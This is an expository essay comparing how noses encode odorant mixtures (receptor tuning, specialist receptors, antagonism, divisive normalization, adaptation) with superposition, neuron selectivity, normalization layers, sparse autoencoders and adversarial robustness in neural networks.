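By the formula, each receptor should respond to about 7% of odorants when odours have ten components. Zwicker and colleagues searched numerically over all on/off matrices, and the best ones agreed with the formula except for small mixtures, where very broad receptors would be too strongly correlated. The formula does not depend on the number of receptor types, so by this reasoning a nose with more types should not have more narrowly tuned receptors.

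With 300 receptor types and ten components, each odorant activates about 21 receptors. Ten odorants can keep half of the 300 receptors on only if many receptors respond to the same odorant, so the overlap is not due to a shortage of receptors. Correlations would be lower if no odorant activated more than one receptor, but keeping half the receptors on would then take odours with about 208 components, and natural odours have tens to hundreds. Such a code would carry close to 300 bits but would identify odorants poorly. If 2,100 odorants were divided evenly among 300 receptors, each receptor would respond to seven of them, and its on/off response would not distinguish the seven.

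Real odorants also vary widely in concentration. A receptor that is only on or off cannot measure concentration by itself, but several receptors with different sensitivities to the same odorant can, because more of them turn on as the concentration rises. Zwicker and colleagues therefore drew sensitivities from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. A narrow distribution puts the receptors' thresholds close together, so they can distinguish small changes in concentration, while a wide one covers a larger range. Published measurements from flies and humans both fit a log-normal distribution whose natural logarithms have a standard deviation of about 1.1. For 300 receptor types, this width predicts a concentration range of about 2.6 orders of magnitude. Zwicker and colleagues knew of no human measurements to check this prediction against.

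Qin, Li and colleagues, in *Statistical properties of the optimal sensitivity matrix for compressed sensing*, also maximised information, and found that the optimal matrix has many zeros and that its other entries are roughly log-normal. They also found that this matrix makes later decoding more accurate. High information alone does not guarantee accurate decoding, as in the case of the seven indistinguishable odorants.

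Their model also gained capacity when odorants could inhibit receptor neurons as well as excite them. A neuron that can only be at rest or excited carries at most 1 bit. If it can also fall below its resting rate, it has three states and carries up to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Flies seem to use inhibition in this way. *Odor-evoked inhibition of olfactory sensory neurons drives olfactory perception in Drosophila* reports experiments in which inhibition encoded odours comparably to activation, and a model based on measured responses in which using both increased coding capacity.

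### A model nose compared with a fly larva

Fernández del Castillo and colleagues made the model more realistic by adding noise and graded responses. Each simulated odour contains a few odorants. Some odorants are frequent but most are rare, and odorants from the same source tend to occur together. Concentrations follow a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 in natural logarithms, so 95% of them span about five orders of magnitude. Because mutual information is hard to estimate for such a model, they maximised a related quantity that is easier to estimate. This method finds a good matrix but does not measure how many bits the matrix carries.

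They optimised the model of the nose one layer at a time. They first optimised the sensing matrix W, keeping its entries positive and giving each neuron one receptor type. They then held W fixed and optimised E, the table of which neuron carries which receptor, keeping the total receptors per neuron fixed. Finally, they optimised the connections from neurons to glomeruli. This order roughly follows biology, in which receptors evolve over generations and wiring forms as each animal develops. It could also have biased the result towards one receptor per neuron, because W had been optimised for neurons of that kind. But optimising W and E together gave similar results, as did several other choices of W.

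In a model with as many receptor types and neurons as a fruit fly larva, neurons that started with random mixtures of receptors ended up with one type each. In a model the size of an adult fly's nose, with 60 receptor types and 1,260 neurons, several types per neuron worked as well as one, because many of the optimised receptors had become near-copies of one another. Shuffling the sensitivities to remove this redundancy made one type per neuron the best arrangement again. In the last step, each glomerulus pooled neurons with the same receptor, as in real animals.

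The larva is a good test case because it has only 21 olfactory receptor neurons, each with its own receptor type. Si et al. (2019), in *Structured Odorant Response Patterns across a Complete Olfactory Receptor Neuron*, measured the responses of all 21 across many odorants and concentrations. The optimised matrix resembled the measured one. In both, sensitivities spanned about six orders of magnitude, most odorants activated several receptors, and some odorants activated more receptors, over a wider range of sensitivities, than others. About 40% of the optimised entries were effectively zero, and the rest roughly followed a log-normal distribution.

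Six orders of magnitude is much more than the earlier estimate from flies and humans, in which a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.1 puts 95% of sensitivities within a factor of about 75. Part of the difference may arise because earlier studies, as Si et al. point out, did not capture the full range of individual neurons' responses.

The match with the larva is also less independent than it looks, because the spread of sensitivities in the model depends on the spread of concentrations, and nobody knows the true spread in nature. Fernández del Castillo and colleagues take the match as a sign that natural concentrations vary widely, so it cannot also confirm the model. They also mention that laboratory concentrations may exceed natural ones by several orders of magnitude. If so, a wild animal might never use much of the broad tuning seen in experiments.

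The comparison suggests that broad tuning is more than a by-product of loosely fitting molecules. Most receptors in the model end up broadly tuned, even though every sensitivity can change freely. Evolution can also produce narrowly tuned receptors, since the migratory locust has highly selective ones.

In the model, frequent odorants get receptors covering a wider range of concentrations. Animals can also adjust how many neurons carry each receptor, without changing the receptor itself. *Adaptation of olfactory receptor abundances for efficient coding* models this adjustment as another way to maximise information. When the odour environment changes, a receptor's share of the neurons may rise or fall depending on how all the other receptors respond, and the paper reports that recent experiments have found such changes. The shares of narrowly tuned receptors should change the most. Duplicate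 neurons would be of little use in artificial networks, because activations there usually have no noise for the duplicates to average out.

### Specialists and dedicated pathways

Mice have far more receptor types than fly larvae, and some mouse receptors respond to only one or a few odorants. To find out why, Fernández del Castillo and colleagues kept the number of odorants at 1,000 and increased the number of receptor types. They called a receptor a specialist if its highest sensitivity was at least 100 times its 99th-percentile sensitivity. Specialists became more numerous as the number of receptor types grew, but they remained a minority. In the 2025 preprint, the team counted at most 27 specialists, or 57 when the optimisation began from a different matrix.

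A receptor could become a specialist by losing all but one of its sensitivities or by gaining one that is very large. When the researchers shuffled the entries of the optimised matrix among receptors, the number of specialists still grew with the number of receptors. This suggests that specialists result from a few very large entries, since shuffling would have broken up rows of unusually small ones. Random entries drawn from a log-normal distribution fitted to the same matrix did not produce such outliers. A specialist in this model is thus an ordinary broad receptor with one extreme sensitivity. This fits the earlier formula, in which a receptor's breadth does not depend on the number of receptor types.

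When a specialist's target is present, the receptor saturates and carries no information about other odorants, which leaves m − 1 receptors to encode the other d − 1 odorants. With 1,000 odorants and 21 receptors, this raises the number of odorants per receptor from 47.6 to 50. With 500 receptors, the number rises only from 2 to 2.002. Specialists may appear in larger noses partly because losing one receptor matters less there. Saturation could also explain why the model did not favour frequent odorants as targets, since they would saturate a specialist more often. A receptor that is too sensitive to every odorant is worse than a specialist. *Normalized Neural Representations of Complex Odors* finds that, in a nose whose neurons inhibit one another, such a receptor can suppress the other channels whatever the odour.

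Insects have more exclusive olfactory channels. Geosmin, which gives wet soil its smell, signals microbes that are harmful to fruit flies. Marcus Stensmyr and colleagues reported in 2012 that geosmin activates a single type of sensory neuron in the fly, which carries the receptor Or56a, and that no other odorant is known to activate this pathway. The neurons lead to their own glomerulus, and activating the pathway stops flies from feeding and laying eggs even when attractive odours are present. Flies also detect carbon dioxide with a dedicated type of neuron, which carries two receptor proteins that work only as a pair. In the male silk moth, one receptor type detects bombykol, the main component of the female's sex pheromone, and triggers the search for her.

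Unlike the model's specialists, these pathways stay separate beyond the receptor, with their own glomeruli and often their own effect on behaviour. They also detect signals that matter a great deal to the animal, whereas the model does not account for how much a signal matters. An odorant present in one odour out of 1,000 can add at most 0.011 bits of information through its presence or absence, while one present in a tenth of odours can add up to 0.47 bits, about 40 times as much. A nose that maximised information would sacrifice detection of the rare odorant for a small improvement in detecting the common one, even if the rare odorant were a deadly poison. Fernández del Castillo and colleagues name this as a limitation of their approach.

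Zwicker and colleagues suggest treating an important odorant as if it were more frequent, which would give it a larger share of the information but perhaps not a dedicated receptor. In the model of Fernández del Castillo and colleagues, frequent odorants got a wider range of sensitivities but were no more likely to have specialist receptors.

Information theory is still useful for studying an existing dedicated channel. *Efficient Olfactory Coding in the Pheromone Receptor Neuron of a Moth* works out which fluctuations in pheromone concentration the receptor neuron encodes best, and compares them with measured properties of pheromone plumes. This comparison can show whether the neuron suits its signal, but not why the moth reserves a neuron for that signal.

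Some evidence suggests that real specialists also respond to other odorants, as the model predicts. Background odours can make it harder for a specialist to detect its target, and the scent of a host plant improves pheromone detection in silk moth neurons. A more direct test would present specialists with common odorants that do not normally occur with their targets.

### When a network gives a feature its own dimension

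Training a network minimises a loss, and some errors can add more to the loss than others. Elhage and colleagues represent this difference with importance weights in their toy networks. These networks can drop a feature, store it in superposition or give it a dimension of its own.

These outcomes can be measured by a feature's dimensionality,

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension of its own scores 1. Two features in opposite directions score 1/2 each, those in a regular pentagon score 2/5, and a dropped feature scores 0. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on many identical features, the scores clustered at such fractions instead of spreading evenly.

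The two-feature code shows how importance and frequency combine. Let an ordinary feature be present with probability p₁ and have importance 1, and let a critical one be present with probability p₂ and have importance I. As before, both features are 0 or 1 and independent, and a dropped feature reads as zero. There is one dimension, so the options have these average losses:

| What the network does | Loss |
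|---|---|
| Keeps only the ordinary feature | I p₂ |
| Keeps only the critical feature | p₁ |
| Stores both in opposite directions | (1 + I) p₁p₂ |

Sharing the dimension is worse than keeping only the critical feature when (1 + I)p₂ is greater than 1. A critical feature present a tenth of the time should get the whole dimension if its importance is above 9, and one present a thousandth of the time needs an importance above 999. The ordinary feature's frequency doesn't affect this comparison as long as that feature is sparse, because halving p₁ halves both losses. A rare signal can therefore get a dedicated channel, but only if missing it does enough harm to make up for its rarity.

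Elhage and colleagues saw abrupt switches with three features in two dimensions, as they had with two features. In the three-feature case, a network can drop the third feature, pair it with one of the others, or give it its own dimension and pair the other two. As features became sparser, the least important ones entered superposition first and the most important last.

None of this shows whether a single neuron will represent a single feature, because a dimension need not line up with a neuron. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons. When features were dense, many neurons represented one feature each. As sparsity increased, neurons began to represent several, and some networks contained both kinds of neuron. A weakness of this toy model was that the hidden ReLU did nothing useful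 for the task, so larger versions tended to learn ways around it.

### Single-feature neurons in language models

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, can be studied directly. Researchers have often assumed that language models' neurons are too mixed for this. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "the parents". The team ranked neurons by their effect on the choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and fixed all the others at their average activation. About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough to reproduce its preference almost perfectly. Circuits built from these neurons were about as small as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders.

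Arora and colleagues measured activations inside each layer, right after the activation function. When they used the layer's output instead, where no activation function singles out particular axes, they needed circuits about 100 times larger. Earlier studies had used the output as their baseline, which made neurons look more mixed than they are.

Changing a single neuron can also have a clear effect. In a test of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", changing the strength of one neuron was enough, for most of the questions, to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron's automatic description mentions the word "is" in references to state capitals. The neuron is therefore a candidate for a dedicated channel, but the experiment does not show what else activates it. A neuron can matter in a small circuit and still respond to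 unrelated things in other texts, much as a specialist receptor responds to other odorants.

Counting dedicated neurons across a whole model is harder because the features are unknown, so any score needs a stand-in for them. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (2026) shows how a stand-in can mislead. Many common words have several meanings, and a neuron that detects the word itself may appear to respond to several concepts. Among pairs of inputs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic, about 57% shared a word form instead of expressing different concepts. The inputs all involved words with several meanings, so the 57% is not an error rate for ordinary text. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. One feature of an autoencoder for GPT-2 responded to 232 such words, including "foot", "church" and "cell", without separating their meanings.

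Evidence on the effect of network size is limited. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Jermyn and colleagues found that adding neurons to each layer of toy models made the neurons less polysemantic but also required more computation. The survey also cites conflicting results on whether single-feature neurons help a model perform better.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) compares "Rosetta neurons", which have a close match in other models, with the rest, and reports that the selectivity of neuron populations diverges as models grow. Rosetta neurons are expected to become more selective relative to the others. For language models, the paper measures selectivity by excess kurtosis, which is high when a neuron strongly affects a few words and barely affects most of the vocabulary. This is close to the definition of a specialist receptor,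 except that it describes a neuron's effect on the output rather than the inputs that activate it.

### What widening a network might do

If networks behave like the model nose, widening a layer should add neurons that have one outlying response on top of many weak ones, rather than make all neurons narrower. The insect pathways and the two-feature calculation also suggest that features that are harmful to miss should be the first to get neurons of their own. This hypothesis does not follow from the model nose, which had no measure of how harmful a miss would be. The results on Rosetta neurons are consistent with a growing minority of selective neurons, but models of different sizes usually differ in depth and training as well as width, and newer ones may have architectures that favour sparse activity. Isolating the effect of width requires networks that differ only in width.

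The hypothesis could fail because the number of features is not fixed. The model nose always had 1,000 odorants, so adding receptors made them less scarce. Elhage and colleagues found that when there are many more features than dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features a network stores. If language has a practically unlimited supply of useful features, a wider network may use its new neurons for features it previously dropped and leave the features it already stored as crowded as before.

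Even if specialized neurons do appear, averaging selectivity over all neurons could miss them. A model nose with hundreds of receptor types had only a few dozen specialists, so a search should focus on the most selective neurons. The harm from missing a signal also has to be measured by how much it increases the training loss. A rare sign of danger may matter greatly to the people using a language model, but if missing it barely affects next-word prediction, training puts little pressure on the network to reserve a neuron for it.

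## How odorants and neural circuits suppress excess activity

An odour with many components can activate too many broadly tuned receptors. *Antagonism in olfactory receptor neurons* (Reddy, Zak and colleagues, 2018) reports that a single odorant typically activates 10 to 30% of glomeruli. Suppose that each of ten odorants activates a random 30% of receptor types, and that any one of them is enough to switch a receptor on. A receptor then stays off with a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so the mixture activates about 97% of the receptor types. Almost any other mixture of ten would do the same, so the two patterns would be hard to tell apart.

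The on/off model of Zwicker, Murugan and Brenner avoids excess activity by making receptors narrower, so that each responds to about 7% of odorants. Animals can also reduce activity without narrowing their receptors. Some odorants block receptors that others would activate, and neurons further along the pathway inhibit one another.

### Odorants that bind without activating

In r = φ(Wc), every odorant that binds a receptor adds to its response. Reddy and colleagues split this into two steps:

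R + X ⇌ RX ⇌ RX*

Odorant X first binds receptor R, and the bound receptor RX may then switch to its active form RX*. Each odorant therefore has, for each receptor, a sensitivity, 1/κ, which sets how readily it occupies the receptor, and an efficacy, η, which sets how much current it produces once bound. Antagonism occurs when an odorant with high sensitivity and low efficacy occupies receptors that another odorant could have activated.

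For odorants at concentrations Cᵢ, the model gives a firing rate of

F = Fmax / (1 + [(1 + Σ Cᵢ/κᵢ) / (Σ ηᵢCᵢ/κᵢ)]ⁿ)

where Fmax is the highest rate the neuron can reach. The exponent n reflects ion channels inside the neuron that open fully only when several messenger molecules attach to them. They have four attachment sites, and n = 4 in the simulations.

An odorant with C/κ = 10 and η = 2 drives the neuron to 92% of its maximum when presented alone. A second odorant, with C/κ = 100 and η = 0.5, binds more but activates less, and reaches only 6% alone. When the two are presented together, the fraction in square brackets is 111/70 and the response is 14%. An additive receptor would always respond to a mixture at least as strongly as to the stronger of its components.

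When odorants occupy nearly all the receptors, the response depends only on an effective efficacy,

η_mix = (Σ ηᵢCᵢ/κᵢ) / (Σ Cᵢ/κᵢ)

This is an average of the efficacies, weighted toward the odorants that bind best. Reddy and colleagues drew the sensitivities from a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 in natural logarithms, which covers about six orders of magnitude. Among ten odorants at equal concentrations, the best then typically binds about nine times as strongly as the second best, so a single odorant largely determines how each receptor responds. Ignoring all the others causes an error of about 40% even for mixtures of more than a hundred odorants, and a smaller error when concentrations differ.

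This dominance depends on the wide spread. With the standard deviation of 1.1 that fitted the published fly and human measurements, the best of ten odorants would typically exceed the second best by a factor of only 1.8, and several odorants would share control of each receptor.

### What competition gains and loses

How much competition suppresses activity depends on the correlation ρ between the logarithms of sensitivity and efficacy. If ρ = 1, the odorant that binds best also activates best. The receptor behaves like an additive one, and a mixture of k odorants activates a share 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of receptors, where p is the share that one odorant activates. If ρ = 0, how well an odorant binds does not predict how well it activates, so the receptor is on with probability p however many odorants are present. For example, ten odorants that each activate 30% of receptors still activate about 30%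 together. Competition therefore keeps total activity level without any neural circuit, but this effect fades gradually as ρ rises from 0 to 1.

This suppression also keeps each odorant from activating most of the receptors it activates alone. In a nose with 250 receptor types, an odorant with p = 0.3 activates 75 of them alone. In an equal mixture of ten odorants with ρ = 0, it dominates only about 25 receptors and activates seven or eight of those. With ρ = 1, all 75 of its receptors are on, but so are about 168 of the other 175.

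To find out which loss is worse, Reddy and colleagues calculated how many bits the pattern of active receptors carries about whether a known odorant is present among unknown ones. The additive code did better when the mixture had fewer than about 1/p odorants (about three for p = 0.3 and ten for p = 0.1), and antagonism did better above that. When the number of background odorants varied from trial to trial, some antagonism was better than none throughout this range of p.

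Reddy and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to recognise 500 odorants, then tested them on mixtures of up to 20. With antagonism, the classifiers identified more of the odorants present for the same number of false positives.

The disadvantage of antagonism appears in mixtures of two odorants. Reddy and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise two odorants separately, then mixed them and made one progressively stronger. The classifier for the weaker odorant stopped detecting it sooner with antagonism than without. When the odorants are equally strong, each suppresses the other. Suppose each alone activates half of the receptors. The other odorant binds better to half of those receptors, and half the time it fails to activate them. Each odorant therefore silences a quarter of the receptors that the other activates alone. Similarly, people report that two equally intense odours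 usually both smell weaker when mixed.

### Evidence from mouse noses

In *Antagonistic odor interactions in olfactory sensory neurons are widespread* (2020), Zak, Reddy and colleagues looked for antagonism in anaesthetised mice that were breathing on their own. The mice carried a fluorescent protein that brightens when their sensory neurons become active. They delivered two odorants separately and together, and compared the responses at the three highest concentrations.

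| Odorants and recording site | Number recorded | Mixture response below the sum | Mixture response below the stronger odorant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl tiglate and isobutyl propionate, glomeruli | 344 | 81% | 42% |
| Ethyl valerate and allyl butyrate, glomeruli | 226 | 77% | 26% |
| Methyl tiglate and isobutyl propionate, single neurons in the nose | 964 | 55% | 22% |

The last column is the better evidence because saturation alone, either of the neuron or of the fluorescent protein, could keep a response below the sum, but it cannot push the response to a mixture below the response to its stronger component. The recordings from the nose also rule out feedback from the olfactory bulb as the explanation. Neurons in the bulb can dampen the signals that arrive in the glomeruli, but no comparable feedback is known to reach the cell bodies in the nose. The percentages in the nose may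 be smaller because recordings from single cell bodies are noisier than recordings from a glomerulus, which pools thousands of neurons.

Zak and colleagues then recorded 129 single neurons while presenting 16 odorants and random blends of 2, 4, 8 or 12 of them, with each component as strong as when presented alone. Suppression became more common and stronger as the blends grew, even when they compared each blend with its strongest component. The result agrees with the model of Reddy and colleagues but does not give a value for ρ. That would require measuring the sensitivity and efficacy of many odorants at the same receptor, which Reddy and colleagues call the key test of their theory.

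Other work in 2020 found both suppression and enhancement. According to Kurian and colleagues, Xu and colleagues imaged about 10,000 neurons in intact mouse tissue, using mixtures of acetophenone, benzyl acetate and citral. Some neurons that responded to acetophenone alone responded less to the mixture, or not at all. Others responded more strongly, including some that did not respond to citral alone but responded more to acetophenone when citral was added. By contrast, Zak and colleagues found only 5 neurons out of 964 whose response to a pair of odorants was significantly larger than the sum of their responses to each one separately.

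Concentration may explain part of this difference, because the comparison by Zak and colleagues used only high concentrations. Kurian and colleagues describe a study by Inagaki and colleagues in which enhancement occurred mainly at low concentrations and antagonism at high ones. The model of Reddy and colleagues shows the same pattern. Near the threshold, two weak odorants can together open ion channels that neither would open alone.

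Many odorants also seem to be antagonists. In *Odorant Receptor Inhibition Is Fundamental to Odor Encoding*, Pfister, Smith and colleagues tested 36 odorants on isolated mouse neurons that respond to indole, a molecule with a floral and fecal smell. The odorants reduced the responses significantly and often abolished them. The team then screened about 800 perfumery odorants on ten related receptors, and 430 of them antagonised at least one. The proportion of odorant–receptor pairs that are antagonistic may be much lower, since it would be about 5% of the pairs tested if each of the 430 blocked only one receptor.

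Results from receptors in cultured cells also need checking in real neurons. Reddy and colleagues introduce antagonism with the example of methyl isoeugenol, which suppresses the response of one mouse receptor to eugenol, the main odorant of cloves. In *Mixture interactions at mammalian olfactory receptors are dependent on the cellular environment* (2021), Corey, Zolotukhin and colleagues used a virus to put that receptor into living sensory neurons of mice. Methyl isoeugenol weakly activated the neurons and did not reduce their response to eugenol. In cultured cells, Corey and colleagues reproduced the antagonism with short pulses but not with long exposure. These findings weaken the case for antagonism between that pair and the evidence from screens in cultured cells. They matter less for the recordings by Zak and colleagues, which came from neurons with their own receptors.

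### Inhibition that follows total activity

Circuits provide a second brake. In the fly's antennal lobe, the insect counterpart of the olfactory bulb, projection neurons carry signals from the glomeruli deeper into the brain, and local neurons spread inhibition between glomeruli. Olsen, Bhandawat and Wilson described the result in 2010 as divisive normalization. In a simplified form, the output of glomerulus i is

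yᵢ = rᵢⁿ / (σⁿ + rᵢⁿ + (gS)ⁿ)

where rᵢ is its input, S is the total input to all glomeruli, and σ and g are constants. If every input grows tenfold and σ is already small by comparison, the outputs barely change, so the pattern depends mostly on which odorants are present and little on how concentrated they are. A glomerulus with a larger input also keeps a larger output than its neighbours. Antagonism can reverse that order, because it acts on each receptor separately.

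The locust has an especially simple circuit for suppressing excess activity. On each side of its brain, a single giant neuron is excited by tens of thousands of cells in the mushroom body and inhibits them all. This inhibition depends on the cells' own activity, whereas the inhibition in the formula above depends on their input.

Zwicker (2016), in *Normalized neural representations of natural odors*, studied what such global inhibition does to a code. Each channel in the model adds up its inputs, as in Wc, and is active if the sum exceeds α times the average over all channels. Multiplying every concentration by the same number scales the sums and the threshold equally, so the pattern of active channels stays the same. Raising α makes the pattern sparser, but the information it can carry falls by a smaller factor than the activity does. With 300 channels, lowering the active share from 50%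 to 1% reduces the capacity from 300 bits to about 24, a factor of 12 for a fiftyfold drop in activity.

Larger mixtures activate fewer channels in this model. Each channel's input is a sum over k odorants, and as k grows, the variation between inputs, relative to their average, falls as 1/√k. Fewer channels then exceed the average by enough to pass the threshold. With α = 1.5 and equal concentrations, Zwicker's approximation gives about 11% of channels active for ten odorants and less than 0.1% for a hundred. The additive receptors approach 100% activity, whereas the antagonistic ones stay near 30%, so varying the mixture size should help distinguish the mechanisms.

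The measurements that Zwicker cites are inconclusive. In mice, about 15% of projection neurons respond to a single odorant and 3 to 10% respond to urine, a complex mixture, which fits global inhibition. In flies, the statistics of activity appear not to depend on the odour, which better fits antagonism with ρ near 0. Real noses probably combine the two mechanisms, and constant activity in the projection neurons could also result from opposing effects that cancel out.

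The shared threshold also lets an oversensitive receptor suppress the other channels. In Zwicker's model, making one receptor 40% more sensitive can be worse for the whole nose than removing that receptor, at least when few channels are active. Global inhibition therefore works well only if the channels have similar average inputs.

### Adapting to a background

Neurons can also reduce their response to odours that have been present for a while. Fly sensory neurons do so within about a quarter of a second, and their gain, the change in response per unit change in concentration, falls in proportion to the background concentration. This is the Weber–Fechner law, which also describes how people judge weight and brightness. Kadakia and Emonet, in *Front-end Weber-Fechner gain control enhances the fidelity of combinatorial odor coding*, modelled how it arises. Over the range of concentrations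 where a receptor is sensitive, the share A of its ion channels that are open follows

A ≈ 1 / (1 + e^ε/(Ks))

where s is the concentration, K is the strength of binding to the open form, and ε is the energy needed to open the channel without an odorant. A small change Δs then changes A by A(1 − A)Δs/s. Feedback raises ε whenever A is above a set level A₀ and lowers it whenever A is below. Once A has returned to A₀, the gain is A₀(1 − A₀)/s, as the law requires. The feedback depends only on how active the channel is, so the same mechanism can serve every receptor type.

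Kadakia and Emonet simulated a nose with 50 receptor types and 150 odorants. They added a new odour to a background and tried to identify it using the sparse optimization of compressed sensing. Without adaptation, accuracy fell almost to zero as the background became more complex. With adaptation, decoding stayed accurate over a wider range of concentrations and backgrounds. Some interference remains because adapting to one odorant also makes the receptors less sensitive to other odorants that bind to them.

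Kadakia and Emonet then added divisive normalization and 2,500 simulated mushroom-body cells, and trained a linear classifier to name 1,000 odours whose concentrations varied ten-thousandfold. Accuracy was above 85% with both mechanisms and about 65% with normalization alone or with neither, so dividing by total activity helped little in this task. They report that in an earlier simulation by Olsen and colleagues, with 19 odours at three concentrations, normalization raised accuracy from 68 to 80%. Kadakia and Emonet suggest that normalization helped less in their own model because its many mushroom-body cells may already separate the patterns.

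### Competition inside networks

A ReLU with a negative bias removes small amounts of interference, but interference grows with the number of active features and the bias stays fixed after training. In the earlier example with 300 channels and 10,000 signals, a threshold of 0.5 was safe with three signals present but let through roughly 30 false reports with ten. Raising the threshold to 0.7 for ten signals would cut false reports to fewer than one on average, but would miss about 4% of the signals present. The best threshold therefore rises with the number of active signals, much as Zwicker's threshold does.

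Normalization layers, which most language models contain, can produce such a threshold. A common type divides the activation vector h by the root mean square of its entries. With k nearly perpendicular features of strength 1, the root mean square and the typical interference on a readout are both about √(k/m). After the division, interference has a typical size of 1 for any k, while the readout of a present feature is √(m/k). With m = 300, that readout is 10 when three features are present and 5.5 when ten are. A fixed bias of about −4 in the next layer would work in both cases.

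The division does not improve the ratio of signal to interference. It also lets a strong feature hide a weak one. If one feature has strength 10 and another has strength 1, the weaker one's readout is 1.7 after the division, which is below the threshold. This calculation shows what a normalization layer could do for features in superposition, but it does not show that trained networks set their biases this way. In a real model, the length of h also depends on how strong the features are and on whatever else the layer contains.

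Antagonism has a closer mathematical match in attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different words. Attention gives each word i a score sᵢ and a value vᵢ and returns

(Σ vᵢ exp(sᵢ)) / (Σ exp(sᵢ))

This is the formula for η_mix, with vᵢ in place of the efficacy and exp(sᵢ) in place of Cᵢ/κᵢ. In both, how strongly an item competes is separate from what it contributes if it wins. The likeness is limited because attention makes words compete for influence on an output, while antagonism makes signals compete for a channel. Features that are active together in one activation vector still add up.

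Researchers have also built competition into the tools they use to interpret neural networks. A TopK autoencoder is a sparse autoencoder that keeps the K largest of its latents, z, and sets the rest to zero. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used this design in 2024 to train an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. Because K directly fixes the number of active latents, training no longer needs the penalty λ‖z‖₁, which also shrinks latents that should be large.

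A fixed K suits some inputs better than others. If K is 10 and an input contains three features, up to seven latents may be active without a feature of their own. If the input contains 20 features, at least ten are left out or share a latent. A latent can also lose sensitivity to its own feature. The feature may be equally strong in two sentences, but its latent may be active in only one because other latents have higher activations in the other. A researcher would then be wrong to infer from the inactive latent that the feature is absent, just as an animal would be wrong to treat a weak odorant as absent when a strong one hides it. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so complex inputs can use more latents than simple ones, though latents still compete to be active.

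### Antagonists and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a network give a wrong answer. In 2019, Thomas Rademaker, Emmanuel Bengio and Paul François proposed that antagonism in immune cells is the same kind of failure. A T cell has to detect a few foreign molecules among a great many of the body's own. Reddy and colleagues compare this task with smelling an odorant against a background. The cell tells the molecules apart mainly by how long they stay bound. In antagonism, molecules that bind too briefly to trigger a response can still prevent the cell from responding to a foreign one.

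Rademaker and colleagues applied standard methods for attacking neural networks to models of this decision. In the simplest models, the attack added many weakly bound molecules, much as an attack on an image classifier slightly changes many pixels. Models with a steeper, more nonlinear response to binding time resisted this attack, and their strongest antagonists were molecules that they almost classified as foreign. The team then gave an image classifier a similar defence that filtered out small perturbations in the input.

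The T-cell models are mathematically similar to antagonism in the nose, but the mechanism differs. Antagonists in these models trigger an inhibitory signal inside the cell, which also reduces the response to the foreign molecules. The effect does not depend on molecules competing for scarce receptors. In both the nose and the T-cell models, many small inputs, each harmless alone, add up in a shared pathway.

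Superposition creates such a pathway in every readout. Suppose 300 channels carry 10,000 features and every overlap between features has the minimum size of 0.057. An attacker can then raise the readout of an absent feature by 0.57, enough to pass a threshold of 0.5, by changing each of the other 9,999 features by only 0.001 in whichever direction raises that readout. Random changes of the same size would shift the readout by less than 0.01 because they would mostly cancel. A code can therefore be reliable for ordinary inputs and still be easy to attack. This estimate is a worst case, since an attacker changes pixels or words and may be unable to adjust thousands of features independently.

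In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found the expected pattern in toy networks, whose vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition set in. In 2025, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition in toy models changed their robustness, and that training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. Their measurements on the image network ResNet18 were consistent with this. Stevinson and colleagues showed that the arrangement of overlapping features predicts which attacks succeed. This could help explain why an attack on one network often works on another with similar training, since the two may arrange their features alike. Stevinson's team found similar effects in a vision transformer trained on small images.

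These results show that superposition alone can make small models vulnerable to adversarial attacks, but other causes are possible. A network can also rely on real but fragile patterns in its data, and an attacker could exploit those even if every feature had its own dimension. The evidence from larger networks comes mainly from adversarial training, which may change many things besides superposition.

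Competition would not necessarily make a network safer. When features compete for a channel, one that occupies the channel without activating it can silence the others, just as the second odorant in the worked example cut a response from 92% to 14%. An attacker would need to find only a few such features, instead of adding up thousands of small overlaps.

### When competition should beat addition

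The crossover at 1/p odorants suggests a prediction for networks, where p would be the share of a layer's neurons that one feature activates on its own. If the analogy holds, a layer where features compete for neurons should preserve more information than one where they add, once more than about 1/p features are active together. For p = 0.05, the threshold is about 20 features. Below the threshold, addition should do better, and competition should mainly make strong features hide weak ones. This prediction rests on a model of receptors, and no result on networks yet supports it.

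If it fails, the most likely reason is that network neurons rarely saturate. Adding the effects of odorants works badly in the nose because a receptor that is already fully active can't respond further when another odorant arrives. A ReLU's output has no upper limit, so each additional feature still changes it. Negative weights also let features partly cancel one another's activity, which additive receptors don't allow. Competition may therefore help only in layers whose outputs saturate, or where a later step uses little more than whether a neuron is active.

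Competition keeps activity steady only if a feature's strength in competing for a neuron is largely independent of how much it activates that neuron, so a network would need separate weights for the two. If each neuron takes the largest of its inputs, the feature that activates it most always wins (the case ρ = 1), and the layer would fill up just as it does with addition.

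## Working out which odorants are present from receptor responses

Antagonism and inhibition stop a mixture from activating nearly every receptor, but the brain must still work out which odorants produced the remaining pattern. It is uncertain how far animals separate mixtures into their odorants, but models of smell describe several ways a circuit could do it. The circuit can estimate the odorants, predict the receptor responses from that estimate, and correct it repeatedly. It can use silent receptors to rule odorants out. It can also compute the odorants from the receptor responses in a single pass. Finding features in a network's activations with a sparse autoencoder poses the same problem, and most sparse autoencoders make only one pass.

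### Predicting the response and correcting the guess

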